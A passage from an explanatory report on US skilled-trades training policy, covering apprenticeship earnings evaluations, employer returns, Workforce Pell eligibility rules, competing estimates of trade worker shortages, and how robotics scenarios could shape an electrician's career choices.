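The researchers warn that this doesn't measure the effect of an apprenticeship. A year before starting, the apprentices earned about $1,300 a quarter less than the comparable workers. Some had probably been between jobs or in work that didn't suit them, and would have partly caught up anyway. The largest gains were in computing and health care, so an average across all four fields would overstate the gains in the trades.

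The newest evaluation has a proper comparison group but does not cover construction. Deutsch, Kuehn and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Registered and Unregistered Apprenticeship*, studied two later federal programmes for apprenticeships in manufacturing, computing and health care. The U.S. Department of Labor released the results in April 2026. The researchers matched more than 1,000 registered apprentices first with users of the public employment service and then with community college students in similar fields. These are the differences in the ninth quarter after people enrolled:

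| Registered apprentices compared with | Share in work | Quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Employment service users | +7.8 points | +$3,230 (29%) |
| Community college students | +8.8 points | +$4,693 (51%) |

In manufacturing, the field closest to the trades, the earnings gain was $1,920 to $3,542, depending on the comparison group. In health care it was $7,980, but the only available comparison group was college students.

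The main doubt about the 29% gain is that employers chose all the apprentices. If they picked people who would have earned 15% more anyway, for reasons that don't appear in the records, the gain would shrink to about 12%. The comparison with college students also depends on when earnings are measured, because apprentices have a job from the start, while college students may still be studying after two years. The earnings gap between the two groups peaked at $6,199 in the third quarter and then narrowed, and a longer follow-up might show it narrowing further. It could also widen, because some of the apprentices had not yet finished.

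Apprentices in unregistered programmes gained too, by $3,368 to $3,490 a quarter. The grants required these programmes to include a mentor, classroom instruction and a recognised qualification. The gains therefore don't show that government approval is pointless, since an employer could call a low-paid helper an apprentice without providing any of these.

### What employers gain

Apprenticeships can expand only if employers offer them. Kuehn, Mills De La Rosa and colleagues (2022), in *Do Employers Earn Positive Returns to Investments in Apprenticeship?*, asked 68 employers in the American Apprenticeship Initiative about their costs and benefits. The typical employer earned a return of 44.3%, or 6.3% a year, from the start of the apprenticeship to five years after its end.

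That result depends on how one values an apprentice's work. The researchers asked each employer how productive the apprentice was compared with a fully qualified worker. An apprentice rated at 60% of a worker who costs $40 an hour would count as producing $24 an hour. The researchers then made low, medium and high estimates of what a qualified worker's output is worth. They also asked employers to value indirect benefits, such as lower staff turnover and a steadier supply of skilled workers. These are the median net gains per apprentice over the whole period:

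| Estimate | Apprentice's own work only | With indirect benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −$7,700 | +$15,700 |
| Medium | −$4,900 | +$17,800 |
| High | +$12,000 | +$49,000 |

On the low and medium estimates, the typical employer loses money unless the indirect benefits are real. They may well be, but employers find it hard to put a price on loyalty, and the benefits for four of the five later years are projections. The survey also had no comparison group of firms that hired trained workers instead. Marotta, Lerman and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Productivity*, note that the 68 employers were not a random sample. To take part, an employer needed at least one apprentice who had finished, which excluded firms whose apprentices had all quit.

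Employers lose a median of about $7,000 to $23,000 per apprentice during training, before counting indirect benefits. They have to earn this back afterwards, which is difficult if the worker leaves. Walton and colleagues found that 71% of people who completed a manufacturing apprenticeship still worked for the employer that had trained them, compared with 52% in construction. Many unionised contractors deal with this by paying into a shared training fund, so that a firm that hires another's former apprentice has also helped to pay for the training.

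## The policy debate over trade schools

Employers often lose money on apprentices during training, which is one reason governments subsidize apprenticeships. But the newest US funding is for courses that last weeks, while an apprenticeship takes years.

### Grants for short courses

Congress created Workforce Pell in July 2025, and it took effect a year later. It extends Pell Grants to job training that was previously too short to qualify. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a course must last at least eight weeks but less than 15, with 150 to 599 hours of teaching. It must also pass three tests:

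1. At least 70% of students finish within one and a half times the normal length.
2. At least 70% of those who finish have a job in the second quarter after they leave.
3. Tuition and fees are no higher than the amount by which graduates' median earnings exceed 150% of the poverty line for a single person.

If 100 people start a course, it can pass the first two tests if 70 finish and 49 of those are in work. The third test, on earnings, is easy to pass. The news site HR Dive puts 150% of the poverty line at $22,590 in 2024, so a course costing $5,000 would pass if its graduates typically earned $27,590, or about $13 an hour for full-time work. Someone who earned $30,000 both before and after the course would count towards a pass, although the course had not raised their earnings. The earnings test won't apply until 2030–31, according to the software vendor Prentus.

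Still, few courses have qualified. The Office of the Governor of Iowa (2026) announced the first in August, a 14-week course for emergency medical technicians at an Iowa community college. Kozlowski (2026) reports in *3 Michigan training programs pass first step for new federal grant* that the federal government had approved about three dozen courses in eight states by late November. Michigan had forwarded only three of 42 applications to the federal government because the other 39 didn't yet meet the 70% standards.

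Most of the federally approved courses in North Carolina don't teach a trade. The state's Department of Commerce listed 11 in November. Nine prepare people for health care, emergency services, truck driving or biotechnology, and the other two teach welding and electrical line work. Work Shift, a news site about job training, reports that only about 330 of the state's more than 50,000 short courses met the criteria. It also found that most states and colleges can't trace graduates who move to another state or work for themselves. That could count against the building trades in particular, where self-employment is common.

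Workforce Pell grants are small, with a maximum of $4,310 for 14 weeks of training and $1,260 for eight (ABC News, *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*, 2026). The government expects the program to cost $3.2 billion over ten years (Education Week, 2026). That is less than 1% of what all Pell Grants would cost over the same period at the current $41 billion a year.

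### A million apprentices and Harvard's grants

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling three departments to plan for more than a million "new active apprentices". A target for new apprentices is very different from a target for active ones. The United States had roughly 680,000 active apprentices in the 2024 fiscal year. If 300,000 people started each year and stayed for 2.3 years on average, 690,000 would be active at any time. Reaching a million active apprentices would then take about 435,000 starts a year, or 300,000 starts with an average stay of 3.3 years. A million new apprentices every year would take more than three times the 300,000 starts.

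The Labor Department reported well over 200,000 new apprentices between January and late 2025, which is close to the pace of earlier years and well short of either target. The administration's 2026 budget proposed merging 11 of the department's training programmes into a single grant with less total funding, according to *What the Trump Administration Is Actually Doing for Skilled Trades* (2026).

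In May 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he was considering taking $3 billion in grants from Harvard University and giving the money to trade schools. That is about as much as Workforce Pell is expected to cost over nine years. But most of the grants were for biomedical research, and Congress had approved the money for specific purposes, so the president couldn't simply redirect it. As of March 2026 the idea had not become policy. In September 2025 Trump described a possible settlement in which Harvard would spend about $500 million on running trade schools, but in February 2026 he said the government had turned down Harvard's job-training offer as inadequate.

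### How Switzerland trains apprentices

In Switzerland about two-thirds of young people go into vocational training after compulsory school, mostly through apprenticeships of three or four years. An apprentice signs a contract with a firm, works there three or four days a week and spends the rest at a vocational school. Someone who also passes the vocational baccalaureate can go on to a university of applied sciences, so choosing a trade at 15 or 16 doesn't rule out a degree.

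Swiss firms offer so many apprenticeships partly because apprentices are cheap. They earn a small fraction of a qualified worker's wage, and surveys of Swiss firms have found that the typical apprentice's work covers the cost of the training before it ends. An American contractor pays apprentices much more and may lose them to a rival afterwards. Even in Switzerland, the government can't create an apprenticeship unless a firm wants to offer one. If the United States copied only the Swiss trade schools, it would have many more trainees but few firms to train them.

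### Enrolment and company pledges

Young Americans have already become more interested in vocational courses. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges, found that public two-year colleges with a strong vocational focus had 11.7% more students in spring 2025 than a year earlier, and nearly 20% more than in spring 2020. Total undergraduate enrolment rose about 3.5% between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The figures for vocational colleges include all their students, such as trainee nurses, so they don't show how many more people were learning a trade.

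Companies have promised to help too. In July 2026 Ford, Google, BlackRock and the clothing company Carhartt founded the Alliance for America's Skilled Trades. Its leaders said it would start with training in 30 states and help to fill hundreds of thousands of jobs, but they didn't say how much the companies would spend (Farley, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026, *Alliance for America's Skilled Trades*). Ford had earlier announced more than $5 million for 2025 and 2026, which it expected to benefit over 100,000 students and teachers (DBusiness, *Ford Convenes Leaders to Tackle Productivity Gap in America's Essential Economy*). That is about $50 per person, enough for a school visit or some equipment but not for training a mechanic.

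The former senator Kent Conrad writes in Roll Call's *Electricians and plumbers will power the AI race* (2026) that Meta's academy trains beginners for five weeks and guarantees graduates work on data centres. The course is too short to be eligible for Workforce Pell grants and far too short to produce a qualified electrician.

### Where the figure of 1.7 million comes from

The Alliance's first report, published in autumn 2026, estimated that the country has to fill 1.7 million skilled trades openings a year until 2035. The Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit Jobs for the Future did the research. According to Ford's *Alliance for America's Skilled Trades Expands with New Companies* (2026), the total covers 124 occupations, and most of the openings come from replacing people who leave. Brasher's *Skilled trades are shrinking, here's how to support them* (2026) reports that retirements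 are expected to outnumber new positions.

So The 74's *Despite rise of AI, more skilled trades training needed, industry leaders say* (2026) was wrong to say that the country needs 1.7 million "additional workers" a year. *America's Skilled Trades Dashboard*, which presents the data, also covers a broad list of occupations, including forklift drivers, assemblers, machine operators and helpers, many of whom learn the job in weeks.

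The report found that formal training produces only 55 workers for every 100 needed. Other researchers using similar methods have estimated very different gaps. Some of the figures below are calculated from the others.

| | Openings a year | People trained a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alliance | 1.7 million | 0.9 million | 0.8 million |
| Lightcast | 1.95 million | 0.65 million | 1.3 million |
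| Area Development | 2.9 million | 1.25 million | 1.7 million |

Lightcast's *New Report Defines 135 Skilled Trade Occupations* (2026) covers slightly more occupations than the Alliance does. Area Development, a magazine about business locations, also used Lightcast's data and gives 1.7 million as the gap, while the Alliance gives the same number for all openings. Anyone who quotes both figures could easily think they confirm each other.

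Like TechForce's gap for technicians, these gaps leave out people who never took a formal course, so they can't be counts of jobs that stay empty. If 0.8 million more trade jobs went unfilled every year, within about 14 months they would outnumber all the openings in US construction and manufacturing in September 2026.

Arizona employers have added 73,000 trade jobs since 2019, while New York has lost 40,000. Texas and North Carolina each gain about 5,000 more skilled workers from other states than they lose. Matt Sigelman, the president of the Burning Glass Institute, said that fast-growing states were "importing the workers that they're failing to train". A new welding school in a state that already loses welders to other states might mostly help employers elsewhere. Nationally, the largest shortfalls were of industrial machinery mechanics and electricians.

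### Whether schools are the bottleneck

Farley, Ford's chief executive, thinks the country has too few training places and has spent too long telling young people to go to college. The Alliance wants more people to hear about the trades at school. A survey for Ford found that 95% of school counsellors considered trade school valuable but only 56% recommended it. Contractors also complain about funding. A report by the Associated General Contractors and others found that 80% of federal spending on higher education goes to traditional degree programmes, according to the Washington Times (2024).

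Farley also expects AI to eliminate up to half of US white-collar jobs within a decade, according to JBizNews. That would make a trade the safer choice, and the evidence on robots suggests that repair work is safe from automation, at least for now. But more trade schools wouldn't necessarily fill the vacancies, even if the work is hard to automate.

Some of the numbers used to argue for trade schools are implausible. Conrad, who advises a group that Meta supports, writes that America needs 500,000 electricians, 300,000 welders and 550,000 plumbers "right now". US employers had 465,840 plumbers and pipefitters in May 2025, so the number of plumbers would have to more than double. Farley and colleagues describe a "gap" of more than 350,000 car technicians by 2029, but that figure almost exactly matches TechForce's estimate of total demand over five years, without subtracting the people who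 will be trained.

The Alliance's own report suggests that retention matters as much as capacity. It found that only 55% of people who start training finish it. If that figure covers the same programmes that produce 55 workers for every 100 needed, they already enrol enough people to close the gap if everyone finished. Nobody will achieve full completion, but raising the rate from 55% to 70% would produce as many extra workers as a 27% increase in places. Farley says trainees drop out partly because they lack childcare or transport, or earn nothing while they train.

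Other critics think the problem is pay. The National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) reports that factory production workers' wage advantage over other workers has shrunk considerably since 2003, which discourages people from entering manufacturing. Trade schools can't fix factory pay, and their graduates may leave for better-paid work. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the shortage of skilled workers as an obstacle to bringing factories back to the United States, but also notes that manufacturing lost about 70,000 jobs after the tariffs of April 2025. Those losses could mean that firms can't find workers or that they want fewer of them.

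The number of apprenticeships could also limit how many workers are trained. The National Association of Manufacturers partly agrees with the critics on this, because its training arm wants more employer-led apprenticeships. Waiting lists would help settle the argument in each trade and town. If schools turn applicants away and local firms hire every graduate, more school places would help. If qualified applicants can't find a contractor to take them on, the government would do better to pay contractors to train them.

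### Whether short courses lead to good jobs

Some critics worry that short courses mainly lead to low-paid work. NPR's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* (2026) describes a nursing assistant course in Minnesota whose students hope for jobs at about $20 an hour. That wage may be an improvement for an unemployed mother of two, but it is much less than a trade pays. EdTrust-New York's *New York Must Build Guardrails to Ensure Workforce Pell Expands Opportunity* (2026) therefore recommends that New York add its own protections to the federal rules.

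Students can also use up their Pell grants, which have a lifetime limit of 12 semesters, or six years. A 14-week course at the maximum award uses 58% of one year's grant, about a tenth of the lifetime total. One course does little harm, but a student who takes several without benefit could have too little left for a degree. The Rhode Island Office of the Postsecondary Commissioner's *RI Workforce Pell Guidelines* (2026) gives this as a reason to begin with a pilot limited to 20 priority occupations.

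College leaders mostly complain that the rules are too strict. Scott Ralls, who runs North Carolina's largest community college, told Work Shift that he had hoped more than one in 32 of its free courses in high-demand fields would qualify. Robert Kelchen, who studies higher education at the University of Tennessee, considers the slow start "more a feature than a bug". The earlier Pell experiments' disappointing results support Kelchen's caution, though a course with 70% completion and good local employers may do better than the average course in those experiments.

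### Whether newcomers would lower wages

Another objection to trade training is that it will push down pay if school leavers and displaced office workers all move into the trades and compete with each other for jobs.

In the hypothetical town with a shortage of electricians, employers wanted to hire as many electricians as were willing to work when pay was $34 an hour, and 112 had jobs. If 20 newcomers are willing to work there at any wage, pay settles at $30 an hour and employment rises to 120. The town gains only eight electricians because 12 other people leave the trade or stay out of it as pay falls. But if a data centre also increases demand by 20 electricians, pay stays at $34 and everyone who wants a job at that wage has one. Crowding therefore depends on whether demand grows as fast as the number of trained workers.

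The trades could gain many newcomers from office work. The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its old trend implied. If one in twenty of the people who would have held those jobs became electricians, the number of electricians would rise by a tenth. Workforce Pell makes this slightly easier because people with a bachelor's degree can use it. Office workers who lose their jobs may also put off electrical work at home, which would reduce demand for electricians at the same time.

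Electricians have some protection from crowding, since newcomers need years of training and a contractor willing to provide it. If the number of apprenticeship places limits how many people qualify, more applicants can't lower qualified electricians' pay, although they could lower apprentices' pay. Crowding would come first in jobs that short courses can teach in a few weeks or months, such as truck driving and basic welding.

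### Immigration and machines

The Associated General Contractors wants more work visas and more training money. A pipefitter who trained abroad could start within months, while a new apprentice needs years. Licensing rules would still delay foreign electricians and plumbers, and extra workers affect wages in much the same way wherever they come from. Immigration policy can also change suddenly. Carscoops cites the raid on Hyundai's plant in Georgia as a sign of the risk companies take when they depend on foreign workers.

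Investing in automation would raise output per worker without adding anyone to the workforce. It makes sense for layout, digging and repetitive welding, where robots are already in use, but it can't yet do much to ease a shortage of people to repair boilers or trace electrical faults. More industrial machinery mechanics would also be needed to maintain the robots, and they are already among the hardest workers to find.

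### A career from 2027 to 2067

An 18-year-old who starts a four-year apprenticeship in 2027 will qualify in 2031 and could still be working in 2067, at age 58. If robotics improves slowly, as in Anthropic's 40-year projection, robots will be cost-competitive at only a tenth of job tasks near the end of that career. In a much faster hypothetical scenario, robots would take over most electrical work in new buildings in 2040 and most repairs in 2055.

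The student can specialise in new buildings or learn a broader mix of installation, repair and control systems. Suppose the specialist earns $9,000 a year more than they would without a trade, and the broadly trained electrician earns $7,000 more. The second figure is close to the gain of about $6,600 that Reed and colleagues found for apprentices. These are the totals if the extra pay ends when robots take over the work.

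| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| New buildings only | 36 years, $324,000 | 9 years, $81,000 |
| Installation, repair and controls | 36 years, $252,000 | 24 years, $168,000 |

Broad training leaves this student $72,000 worse off than specialist training if progress is slow and $87,000 better off if it is fast. It is the better choice if the chance of fast progress is above about 45%, or 47% if later earnings are discounted at 3% a year. A cautious student might choose it even if the chance is lower, because its worst outcome is twice as good as that of specialist training. The example assumes specialists earn more. If they don't, broad training is at least as good whether progress is slow or fast.

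Stackable credentials, which count towards a later qualification, are useful for the same reason. Workforce Pell requires courses to lead to credit towards at least one longer certificate or degree. Suppose the specialist has to retrain in 2040, and the credits let them skip one year of a two-year course in maintaining automated equipment. At a wage of $50,000 a year, that would save them $50,000 in lost pay. If robots never arrive, the specialist will have lost little by choosing a course that carried credit over an equally good one that didn't.

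Robots could also improve faster than this. If they took over both kinds of work in 2035, the broadly trained electrician would have earned extra pay for only four years, a total of $28,000. But apprentices earn wages from the first day and usually have little or no tuition debt, so an early breakthrough would hurt them less than someone who had borrowed heavily for a private trade school.
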